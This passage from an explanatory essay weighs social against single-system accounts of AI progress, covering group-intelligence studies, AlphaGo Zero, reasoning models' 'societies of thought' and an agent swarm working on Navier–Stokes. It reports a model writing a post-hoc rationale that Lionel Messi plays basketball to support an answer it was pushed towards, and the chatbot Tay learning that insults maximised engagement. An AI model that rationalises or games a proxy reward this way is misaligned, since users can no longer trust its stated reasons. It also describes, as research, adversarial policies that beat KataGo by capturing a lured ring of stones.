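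Evans and colleagues cite *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), in which Woolley, Chabris and colleagues asked whether groups have something like the general intelligence that psychologists measure in individuals. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and statisticians can summarise this tendency as a single factor. Woolley's team randomly assigned 699 people to 192 groups across two studies. In the first, 40 groups of three worked for up to five hours on a range of tasks. In the second, 152 groups of two to five solved puzzles, negotiated, brainstormed and made moral judgements.

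Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the rest. One factor, called *c*, accounted for 43% of the variation in the first study. It correlated only weakly with the average intelligence of a group's members (0.15) and with that of the cleverest member (0.19). Groups scored higher on *c* if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, if members took more equal turns speaking, and if the group included more women.

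Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta (2017) found nearly the opposite in *Smart Groups of Smart People*. In three studies with 312 people, individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, and neither turn-taking nor the number of women mattered. They concluded that a group's intelligence depends mostly on how intelligent its members are.

Christoph Riedl and colleagues (2021) then combined 22 studies, covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups, in *Quantifying Collective Intelligence in Human Groups*. They again found a c factor, and how a group worked together predicted it better than its members' individual skill did. This is stronger evidence than Bates and Gupta's because it draws on more than sixteen times as many participants, but it is not independent of the original study, since Woolley is a co-author. Individual skill still mattered, though its measured importance depends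 on who takes part. If all the members are about equally able, differences in ability can't explain much of the variation in group performance.

Even if the collective intelligence factor c is real, it supports the social claim less than Evans and colleagues imply. The evidence for it shows that some small groups are reliably better than others, but doesn't compare groups with the same people working separately or cover groups of thousands.

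### Large and small research teams

Scientists increasingly work in teams. In *The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge* (2007), Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Brian Uzzi examined 19.9 million papers and 2.1 million patents. The average number of authors on a science or engineering paper rose from 1.9 to 3.5 over 45 years, and team papers attracted more citations than single-author papers.

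But large teams are not simply better versions of small ones. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans, the first author of the *Science* article on collective AI, studied more than 65 million papers, patents and software products in *Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology* (2019). They scored each work by how later work cited it:

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

Here a is the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its references, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only its references. If six later works cite only the paper, two cite both and two cite only the references, D is (6 − 2)/10 = 0.4. A high score suggests that the paper opened a new direction and made its sources less relevant, while a negative score suggests that it developed existing work.

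Wu and colleagues found that small teams scored higher on a citation-based measure of originality, and that scores fell steadily as teams grew. Small teams also drew on older and less popular work, while large teams built on recent successes. This could be partly because different problems attract teams of different sizes, but most of the difference remained when they compared the same scientists in larger and smaller teams. The measure is imperfect, since authors also cite papers out of habit or courtesy.

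These findings suggest that a scientific community gains from having many separate small teams. This is still a social explanation of progress, but the findings count against the simpler idea that a bigger group thinks better. They also complicate the *Science* article's advice that effective groups have hierarchy. Evans's own paper with Fengli Xu and Wu, *Flat Teams Drive Scientific Innovation* (2022), found more novelty in teams with less hierarchy.

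### The idea production function

Economists use an *idea production function* to describe how the number of researchers affects the growth of knowledge. In the version that Charles Jones introduced in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), the rate at which new ideas appear is

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^φ

A is the stock of existing ideas, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. It is positive if earlier discoveries help later researchers, and negative if new ideas are harder to find because the easy ones have already been found.

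The *parallel-work exponent*, λ, describes how effective research effort grows with the number of researchers. Multiplying their number by ten multiplies effective effort by 10^λ, which is ten if λ is 1 and about 3.2 if λ is 0.5. At λ = 0.5, a tenfold gain would take a hundred times as many researchers. λ may be below 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work, spend time keeping one another informed, or become less able on average as a field recruits more widely.

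λ also puts a number on the difference between more thinkers and faster ones. If the same researchers all worked ten times as fast, with equipment that kept up, they would do ten years' work in one, and the extra work would not suffer from crowding. With λ at 0.5, making every member ten times faster is therefore worth about three times as much as having ten times the members. A low λ favours the single-system view, which expects progress from better members, while a λ near 1 favours large groups.

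Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb (2020) measured the returns to human research in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers, then divided growth by that number to get research productivity. The number of transistors on a computer chip had doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but keeping up that pace in 2014 took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had at the start. In the US economy as a whole, research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41, so growth had slowed by nearly half. They also found falling productivity in research on crop yields and medicine.

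The doubling argument that Hutter repeats assumes that φ in the idea production function is 1, so that every doubling takes the same amount of research. The chip industry achieved its steady doublings only by constantly adding researchers, so the assumption fails even for one of the most successful technologies in history, at least when people do the research.

Bloom and colleagues' main calculation counts every researcher in full, which sets λ at 1. If λ is really 0.5, an 18-fold increase in chip researchers raised effective effort only about 4.2-fold, and productivity per unit of effective effort fell by a factor of 4.2 instead of 18. Some of the apparent decline would then come from crowding, and the difficulty of finding ideas would have risen more slowly than the main calculation implies. Because the number of researchers and the stock of ideas grew together, it is hard to separate the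 two explanations with these data. Both limit how much a human scientific community can speed up by hiring. Faster AI researchers would avoid the crowding, but they would still face ideas that are harder to find.

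## AlphaGo Zero: a single system that learned without human games

Knowledge of the board game Go is a clear example of cumulative culture. Over thousands of years, players worked out good moves, copied them from one another and passed them on in proverbs and books. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero surpassed this knowledge within days without using any of it, which is the strongest precedent for the single-system view.

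In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. There are far too many possible positions for a computer to check them all. The AI company DeepMind built AlphaGo, the first program to defeat a world champion. Early versions of AlphaGo began by imitating human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which was given the rules and began by playing random moves.

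### How the program learned

AlphaGo Zero combines a neural network with a search procedure. For any position, the network gives each move a probability, p, and estimates who will win with a number, v, between −1 and +1. The search then looks ahead by running 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation follows a line of play until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined, and the network evaluates that position. At every step along the way, the simulation picks the move with the highest value of

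Q + c · p · √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this move)

Q is the average evaluation of the positions the move has led to so far, and c is a constant. At first the search mostly favors moves the network rated highly. As visits add up, Q counts for more, so a move that keeps leading to good positions gets more simulations even if the network rated it poorly.

The search therefore usually recommends stronger moves than the network does alone, and training makes the network imitate it. Suppose that early in a game the network gives a move a probability of 10%, but the search spends 1,200 of its 1,600 simulations on it. The search probability, π, is then 75%, and training pushes the network's figure up towards that. Training also pushes v towards the game's actual result, z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Apart from a small penalty that keeps the network's weights from growing too large,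 the error that training reduces is

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

A better network makes the search stronger, and the stronger search gives the network better moves to imitate. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network played 400 games against the best one so far and replaced it if it won more than 55%.

### Results without human games

In its first three days, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself. After 36 hours it overtook the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. DeepMind then trained a larger network from scratch for 40 days and 29 million games. This network beat AlphaGo Master, the strongest earlier version, by 89 games to 11.

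The table gives each program's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

| Program | Used human games | Earlier result | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | Beat the European champion, 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1, 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | Beat top professionals 60–0 online, 2017 | 4,858 |
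| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | No | – | 5,185 |
| The same network without search | No | – | 3,055 |

Unlike AlphaGo Zero, Master used hand-made descriptions of positions and fast simulated games as well as human games, so the match between them doesn't isolate the effect of the human games. Silver and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison by training an identical network to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted them better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of training. Self-play therefore did better than imitation alone. The comparison didn't test whether human games would have been a useful starting point for self-play, but they weren't necessary.

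AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered much of what people knew about Go. After three hours of training it captured stones greedily, like a beginner, and by 19 hours it was playing for territory and influence. It found several *joseki*, the standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later replaced some of them with previously unknown variations. It was slow to understand ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early, so the order in which people learn Go apparently depends partly on how it is taught.

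AlphaGo Zero's successor, AlphaZero, extended the method to chess and the Japanese game shogi, using a single design for these games and Go. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that it was slightly stronger at Go than AlphaGo Zero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero beat the conventional chess program Stockfish while examining 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

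### Is self-play a kind of society?

A defender of the social claim could reply that AlphaGo Zero never learned alone, because it always had an opponent. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) describes a version of Go with only one player. The best strategy is to place stones around the edge of the board, and once a learner finds this strategy, it has nothing left to learn. Adding a second player turns this trivial puzzle into a game that has occupied people for millennia. In self-play, the opponent improves along with the learner, so it is never far too strong or too weak. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) adds that a beginner who trained only against a grandmaster would never win, and so would get no signal to learn from.

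Competition was clearly essential, but AlphaGo Zero competed against a copy of itself. Leibo and colleagues say that successful self-play programs generally also play against many of their past versions. AlphaGo Zero instead generated its training games by having the best current version play both sides. Earlier versions influenced it only through stored games, and it trained on the latest 500,000, roughly the last seven hours of play in the three-day run.

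The copies also had no separate knowledge to combine. DeepMind must have run many games at once, since 4.9 million games in 72 hours is about 19 a second. If a typical game lasts 200 moves, at 0.4 seconds each, playing all the games one after another would have taken about 12 years. Running them in parallel saved time, but in principle one pair of copies could have produced the same training data. The finished player was a single network with its search, and it beat Master without the other copies.

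### What people supplied

People still contributed a good deal to AlphaGo Zero. Silver and colleagues report giving it the rules, the scoring system, the board's grid layout and the fact that a position keeps its value when rotated or reflected. They based the network's design on research in image recognition. AlphaZero later did not use rotations and reflections, but people had still invented the games it played and its learning method.

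A society built the learner, but it didn't supply the strategic knowledge that made the learner superhuman. The relevant measure is the program's gain in ability during training, all of which came from improving one network.

AlphaGo Zero is weaker evidence for recursive self-improvement. It became better at Go through a fixed learning procedure that people had written, and it could not invent a better one.

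A more serious limitation is that Go is a narrow problem. A computer can simulate the game perfectly, easily play millions of games and always tell who won. Most problems have no such clear result, and a system trained on a poor substitute can learn the wrong lesson. In Quanta Magazine (2018), Pedro Domingos gives the example of the chatbot Tay, which learned that racist insults were the best way to maximise engagement and was taken offline in less than a day.

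### The weakness that self-play missed

Even in Go, self-play left a serious weakness. KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, learned by much the same method as AlphaZero. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it. Training this adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo playing at a superhuman setting, but lost to human amateurs.

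The adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. More search helps, but the adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. One of Wang's co-authors, a Go expert, learned the strategy by studying the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online without computer help.

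KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original adversary stopped winning, but further training taught it a variant that worked. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences:

- **Training on examples of the attack.** KataGo's developers kept adding positions, but a new adversary still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.
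- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** After nine rounds, a new adversary trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 positions per move. It won only 4% when the defender searched 4,096.
- **A different type of network.** A program built on a vision transformer, a design that processes the board in another way, lost 78% of games to an adversary trained against it.

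Because the third program had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause. A program that plays only against itself may never explore the positions that both sides misjudge. Both teams suggest that training against a varied population of opponents could produce more robust programs, though neither tested this in Go.

The best evidence in this case for the social claim is that a very different and much weaker player exposed a blind spot that a thousand more copies of KataGo would have shared. But a large and varied community of enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the flaw before they did. Finding it took an opponent trained for the purpose, which, like KataGo, learned by playing many games.

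Although these programs didn't need human culture to learn the game, their discoveries have become part of that culture. According to Leibo and colleagues, AlphaZero's surprising sacrifices for a better position influenced professional chess.

### The era of experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, who helped found *reinforcement learning*, want to extend this way of learning beyond games. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that AI models are using up the human data that could still improve them, and that new theorems and technologies lie outside that data anyway. Silver and Sutton expect future agents to learn mainly from the results of their own actions.

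In their view, a model that learns from human ratings can't discover a strategy its raters fail to appreciate. A model that imitates human thought also picks up human mistakes. A model trained on the best answers of 1,000 years ago might have explained physics in religious terms, and only experiments could have corrected it. They therefore want rewards based on measured results, such as a patient's resting heart rate or the strength of a new material.

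Their main example is AlphaProof, which DeepMind modelled on AlphaZero. It learned from about 100,000 formal proofs by people, then generated a hundred million more, and in 2024 became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Mathematics is much broader than Go, but AlphaProof kept Go's main advantage because it worked in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check whether a proof is correct (*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). Since it also started from human work, it shows that a system can achieve a lot with a little human data, but doesn't show that a system can do so without any.

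Silver and Sutton accept that the game-playing programs never moved from simulations with a precise reward to open-ended problems. They suggest letting users choose and adjust the reward. For example, an agent could track heart rate, sleep and steps for someone who wants to get fitter, and that person could correct it if it pursued the wrong thing. This might work for fitness, where the user notices bad results fairly soon, but it is less reassuring where mistakes stay hidden for years or can't be undone.

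Real-world experience is also slow to gather. If each trial took a day, a laboratory running 1,000 at a time would need more than 13 years to match the number of games AlphaGo Zero played in three days. Silver and Sutton themselves say this delay may naturally slow AI self-improvement.

Silver and Sutton now run companies built on the idea. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that Silver's start-up raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, Europe's largest seed investment, to pursue superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Sutton co-founded Oak Lab, which aims to build agents that never stop learning. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* summarises his "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent must keep updating what it knows.

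Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues agree that AI needs to generate new data of its own, but they expect that data to come from interacting with other agents. A lone learner in a small, unchanging world soon settles into a routine and stops learning, whereas other learners keep changing the world around it. They think two-player contests are not enough, because skilled players end up with a small set of strategies that beat one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. But if the world is as large as Sutton says, a lone learner need not run out of things to discover.

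The two approaches can be combined. DeepMind trained AlphaStar, which rivalled champions at the video game StarCraft II, against several pools of opponents that forced it to learn different strategies. Three of the people who built it have joined Silver's company.

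## Reasoning models that debate within one chain of thought

A *reasoning model* is a language model that writes out a long *chain of thought* before it answers. Like AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games, reasoning models improve by trial and error, but they start from an enormous amount of human writing. Evans and colleagues say that the chain of thought contains a "community conversation", which would make even a single model a small society.

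Training such a model has two main stages. The model first learns to predict the next *token*, a small piece of text. It is then trained by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Suppose it makes eight attempts at a maths problem and gets three right. The method behind DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, gives each right attempt 1 and each wrong one 0, then subtracts the group's average of 3/8, or 0.375. Before rescaling, a right attempt scores 1 − 0.375 = 0.625 and a wrong one −0.375. Training then makes the text of right attempts more likely and that of wrong ones less likely. Any habit that is more common in right attempts therefore tends to spread, even if nobody intended it to.

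Mowshowitz explains in *On DeepSeek's r1* that DeepSeek rewarded correct answers and formatting. It didn't grade the thinking, except to stop the model from mixing languages. But DeepSeek also used a small set of starter examples to make the reasoning more readable, so some of R1's habits may come from those examples rather than the reward.

### Reasoning as argument

In *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that human reasoning evolved more for persuading others and judging what they say than for solving problems alone. This would explain why people easily find reasons for what they already believe but are better at spotting flaws in other people's arguments than in their own. The bias misleads a person who thinks alone, but in a group, others who disagree can catch the mistakes.

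Their best-known evidence comes from a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on its other side? The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Most people choose E and 4, or E alone.

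David Moshman and Molly Geil gave 143 students a task of this kind in *Collaborative Reasoning* (1998). Only 9% of those working alone solved it, compared with 75% of groups of five or six. If each person has a 9% chance of solving it, the chance that at least one will is 38% for five people working separately and 43% for six. The groups did better than this, so discussion helped, though there were only 20 groups.

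### Counting voices

In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) looked for similar exchanges inside two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. Evans and Agüera y Arcas are among the co-authors. The team gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to these models and to four ordinary chat models told to reason step by step. Two of the chat models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-2.5-32B, are good comparisons because they share base models with R1 and QwQ.

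The team used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to count four conversational behaviours in each chain of thought, as well as emotional roles that sociologists use to describe small groups. The table shows how much more often the reasoning models displayed each behaviour, in percentage points, after the team controlled for the problem and the length of the text.

| Behaviour | R1 compared with V3 | QwQ compared with Qwen-2.5 |
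|---|---|---|
| Asking a question and answering it | 34.5 | 45.9 |
| Shifting to another perspective | 21.3 | 37.8 |
| Conflict between perspectives | 1.2 (not significant) | 29.3 |
| Reconciling perspectives | 19.1 | 34.4 |
| Negative emotional roles | 16.2 | 45.0 |

R1 hardly differs from V3 in conflict, the behaviour that matters most to a claim about debate. The study reports this result only in a supplementary table. R1 showed more negative emotional roles, but these include expressing uncertainty as well as disagreeing.

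The behaviours were more common on harder problems. R1 averaged six conflicts per problem on a test of graduate-level science and half a conflict on simple true-or-false logic. These are raw counts, so the difference is partly due to longer reasoning on hard problems.

The judge also estimated how many perspectives each chain of thought contained. An independent review, *a closer look at the societies of thought paper*, estimates from a graph that the averages were 2.9 for reasoning models and 1.4 for the others. The judge then filled in a short personality questionnaire for each perspective. The perspectives in reasoning models varied more in agreeableness and neuroticism than those in the other models, but less in conscientiousness.

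One task was to rewrite the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire". The judge found seven perspectives in R1's reasoning, including a "semantic fidelity checker", and only one in V3's. Both models' final versions used "hurled" and "flames".

Kim and colleagues tested the judge on transcripts of 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated strongly with the true numbers (0.86), and when there were two speakers, it attributed 82% of the words to the right speaker. But every debate had at least two speakers, so the test can't show whether the judge would wrongly find several people in the notes of one person thinking alone.

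The judge's instructions make that mistake likely. They list "wait", "but", "let me check" and a move from calculation to verification as possible signs of a new perspective, and they tell the judge to treat each identifiable shift as a boundary. One student who adds up a column of numbers and then checks the total could therefore count as two voices.

### Amplifying surprise inside the model

Finding conversation in good reasoning doesn't show that conversation makes it good, so Kim and colleagues intervened in a smaller model trained on R1's output. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into thousands of features that people can often interpret. They picked a feature that responds to expressions of surprise or realisation such as "Oh!", and which was active mostly in conversational text. As the model wrote each token, they changed its activity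 at one layer from h to

h + s · d

where d is the feature's direction and s is the strength of the push.

They tested the model on 1,024 puzzles from the Countdown game, where players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player can combine 25, 30, 3 and 4 to make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8% when s was +10 and fell to 23.8% when it was −10. The push also increased all four conversational behaviours, even after the team allowed for the length of the text.

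The headline accuracy gain has no such adjustment for length, and in the published example the push made the reasoning far longer. The model had to make 75 from 46, 54, 52 and 77. Without the push, it wrote one short paragraph and used numbers it had not been given, whereas with the push it tried many combinations before finding (46 + 54) + (52 − 77). Extra attempts alone would help on a puzzle like this. The model also checked its results about six more times per puzzle with the push, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of conversation from the effect of checking.

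Randomly chosen conversational features raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points more than randomly chosen non-conversational ones, which gives a better idea of how much conversation matters in general. This supports the theory, but the effect is much smaller than the doubling.

The *Science* article claims that conversational structure "causally accounts for" the accuracy advantage of reasoning models. But in its statistical analysis, social behaviours account for only about 7 of the estimated 26 percentage points, plus 1 more by encouraging strategies such as checking. These figures rest on correlations between behaviours that the judge counted.

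### Rewarding only accuracy

Kim and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on Countdown from scratch. Correct answers made up 90% of the reward and correct formatting the other 10%. Over 250 training steps, accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%, and the model began to ask itself questions and contradict itself more often, though the reward didn't depend on either. Reconciliation hardly increased. Shifts of perspective increased until about step 160 and then declined as the model learned to reach answers with fewer of them.

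By step 120 the judge identified two characters, one trying combinations and the other commenting on the lack of progress. Kim and colleagues take the word "we" in the text as a sign that the characters recognised themselves as a group. But mathematicians working alone also write "we need to find", and the model was probably trained on many textbooks.

The best evidence for dialogue comes from the team's next experiment. Before reinforcement learning, they trained some copies of the model on 500 conversations in which two to four characters solve Countdown puzzles, and other copies on single-voice solutions to the same puzzles.

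| Model and training step | After dialogues | After monologues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B, step 40 | 38% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 70 | 11% | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 150 | 40% | 18% |

The two Qwen versions ended at almost the same accuracy, so dialogue only made Qwen learn faster. The gap in accuracy between the Llama versions stayed large. Training on Countdown dialogues also helped models learn to spot false political claims, but that test had no monologue version for comparison, so any practice at step-by-step reasoning might have helped as much.

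The dialogues and monologues also differed in more than the number of voices. The instructions for writing the dialogues said that disagreement can help. A character in the sample dialogue stops to recalculate, while the sample monologue goes straight to the answer. Models that learned from dialogues may simply have seen more examples of characters noticing and correcting mistakes.

### Is checking enough?

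Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, had already studied the same game and the same two small models, without using multiple characters. After identical training, Qwen solved about 60% of puzzles and Llama about 30%. Before this training, Qwen tended to check its results and to *backtrack*, or abandon a failing approach, while Llama rarely did either.

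They then trained Llama on worked examples of these habits before reinforcement learning, and it caught up with Qwen. Examples of the same length filled with meaningless placeholders left it at 30–35%, so longer text alone did not help. Examples that reached wrong answers worked as well as correct ones, provided they contained the habits. Llama also caught up after further training on mathematical web pages selected for these habits, so a model can learn the habits from human text.

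These results explain much of what Kim and colleagues found without assuming a society inside the model. "Wait, that can't be right" is a check on an earlier step, but the judge also counts it as a conflict of perspectives. In Kim and colleagues' analysis, checking and similar strategies contribute almost nothing independently to the reasoning models' advantage. But statistics cannot reliably separate the effects of social behaviour and checking when the same sentence can count as both. A fair test would compare dialogues and monologues with equal amounts of checking and backtracking, and neither team ran one.

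In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) prevented several models from writing conversational words such as "wait", "hmm", "but" and "oh". For QwQ-32B, which Kim and colleagues also studied, accuracy on three mathematics competitions changed from 91% to 96%, from 73% to 71% and from 67% to 68%, while its reasoning became 16–31% shorter. Prompting it to skip its thinking cut accuracy on the last competition to 40%. Its accuracy clearly depended on reasoning, but not on these words. The models could still check their work without them, although accuracy on one set of visual problems fell by 7 points.

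*Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) similarly found that other words can introduce the necessary checks when "wait" is suppressed. Counting such words is therefore a poor way to measure debate within a chain of thought, which could still occur in plainer language.

In later studies, extra thinking has mixed effects. *VERS* (2026) found that stopping a model once it had given the same answer four times in a row reduced its accuracy, so some of the later thinking was useful. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) found that further reasoning can also turn a correct interim answer into a wrong one.

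On questions of safety, the deliberation often seems to have little effect on the decision. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) tested four open reasoning models on whether to comply with a request or refuse it. The final decision hardly ever depended on anything after the first 20% of the thinking. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes an ordinary chat model that researchers pushed towards answering "yes" to a question about sport. To support the answer, it wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. Mercier and Sperber describe the same fault in people who, when reasoning alone, find arguments for a conclusion they have already reached. In these cases, the chain of thought is more like one person reasoning alone than a group debating.

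### One set of weights

One network with one set of weights (the numbers that training adjusts) writes every voice. The newsletter Import AI (2026) connects the study with a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, who described language models as "simulators". On this view, a model can produce many characters, much as a novelist can write a quarrel between invented people. The debate may help the model reason, but it still draws only on the information that one model has.

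Human groups do better than a model debating itself, partly because their members know different things and make different mistakes. Kim and colleagues cite research suggesting that groups gain most from authentic dissent. A model that objects to its own suggestion is closer to someone playing devil's advocate. The voices in its chain of thought may share a blind spot, as copies of the Go program KataGo did.

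The independent review of the study concludes that dialogue helps reasoning, but lists three possible explanations for what happens inside the model. The model may have learned that certain phrases are useful. It may contain separate internal representations of different reasoners that exchange ideas. Or it may combine competing hypotheses in a way that only looks like conversation. Kim and colleagues say they don't aim to settle whether the text is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of a discussion. The *Science* article, by contrast, refers to a society "debating inside every reasoning model".

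*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that R1 was generally no better than V3 at working out what other people believe. One might expect R1 to be better at this if training on accuracy had produced a society. R1 did much better on one test once the researchers removed the multiple-choice options, so the format may have hidden some of its ability. These tests are also only indirect evidence about whether training produced a society, because writing both sides of an argument is a different skill from tracking what someone knows.

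It is also unclear how far the findings apply to newer models. R1 and QwQ date from the first half of 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) found that compressed reasoning models still wrote many words of hesitation, and that discouraging 50 of these words shortened the reasoning without reducing accuracy. But hesitation doesn't show that a model is debating with itself. Outsiders also can't examine the reasoning of models whose developers hide it, as OpenAI did with o1.

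The voices in R1's chain of thought are not separate members of a group, which matters more to the dispute between the two views than whether the text sounds like a conversation. Nobody can take one voice out and measure what it can do alone. The nearest fair comparison would be between one long debate and several independent attempts by a model that use the same total number of tokens and have their answers pooled. Even if the debate did better, reinforcement learning would still have improved a single model by changing its weights. The single-system view is compatible with inner dialogue being a good technique for a mind to learn.

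### Models as cultural technology

The technique may still have a social origin, since models learned to write from human arguments. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that people should see large models mainly as a new way to use what others have written, like print or a library, rather than as intelligent agents. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is in effect drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote.

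Farrell and colleagues compare models with markets and bureaucracies as well as with libraries. Like a price, a language model condenses what many people know and loses much of the detail. It can also rearrange the material, for example by turning a plain argument into flowery prose. They think chatbots seem like agents for the same reason that characters in stories seem like people.

Evans is an author of both this article and the later one on the intelligence explosion, but the two are hard to reconcile. The earlier article suggests that models with different perspectives could debate one another, which anticipates the society of thought. Yet it also says that large models are no more agents than library catalogues were, and that making them bigger won't change this. The later article expects billions of AI agents to interact as "socially intelligent minds", which they could not do if they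 were like library catalogues.

Farrell has kept to the earlier position. In a follow-up quoted in New Savanna's *LLMs as cultural technologies* (2025), he writes that the cultural view "pushes Singularity thinking to one side". In an article for the Knight First Amendment Institute, he and Shalizi call it a category error to regard large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

One reply is that a person also absorbs a culture and then acts as an individual. Einstein learned German and mathematics from other people, but he was still an individual thinker rather than a store of their knowledge. Farrell and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They say that besides absorbing culture, people can test beliefs against the world, revise them and choose new goals, and that without such innovation "there would be no point to imitation". They accept that an artificial system could in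 principle do the same, but thought in 2025 that existing ones were very far from it.

Reinforcement learning weakens their case, because it rewards a model for being right rather than for imitating its training text. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, Qwen went from solving almost no Countdown puzzles to solving more than half without seeing any more human writing. AlphaProof likewise learned mainly from proofs it generated itself. Gandhi and colleagues' results suggest that such training works best on a model that has already learned good habits from human text, but a trained model keeps those habits when it runs alone.

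## Swarms of AI agents

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a swarm of AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. Swarms are a better test of the social claim than the voices in one model's chain of thought, because each agent runs separately, with its own instructions and reading. Researchers can therefore compare what one agent achieves alone with what the group achieves.

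### Navier–Stokes in 88 hours

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and people use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. For about 90 years nobody knew whether the equations allow the speed of a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a proof that they do. In the solution, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid at rest and produces a vortex that spirals inward, shrinking and speeding up while its energy stays finite.

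On 1 September, OpenAI began using an unreleased model to work on every open problem on the Clay Institute's list and a few others. It ran the model as groups of agents that could message others in their group, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. The groups received different versions of each problem. For example, some tried to prove that fluids always stay smooth, while others tried to prove the opposite.

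Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours on an easier problem, the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity (the internal friction that tends to smooth a fluid's motion). They showed that the motion can break down under these equations even with no outside force. This result led OpenAI's researchers to move agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and give them the Euler result to build on. The researchers encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to other groups.

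The group that found the proof had received ideas in this way and had about 10,000 agents running at once. It finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, an earlier OpenAI model, spent another 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, the formal language AlphaProof used, so that a computer could check every step. OpenAI doesn't explain how the agents checked one another's ideas before that.

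The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. They mostly worked alone, sending one message for every 48,000 tokens, which is about the length of a short book. The swarm was much more loosely connected than the machines Good had imagined, which would communicate so closely that nobody could say whether they were one or many.

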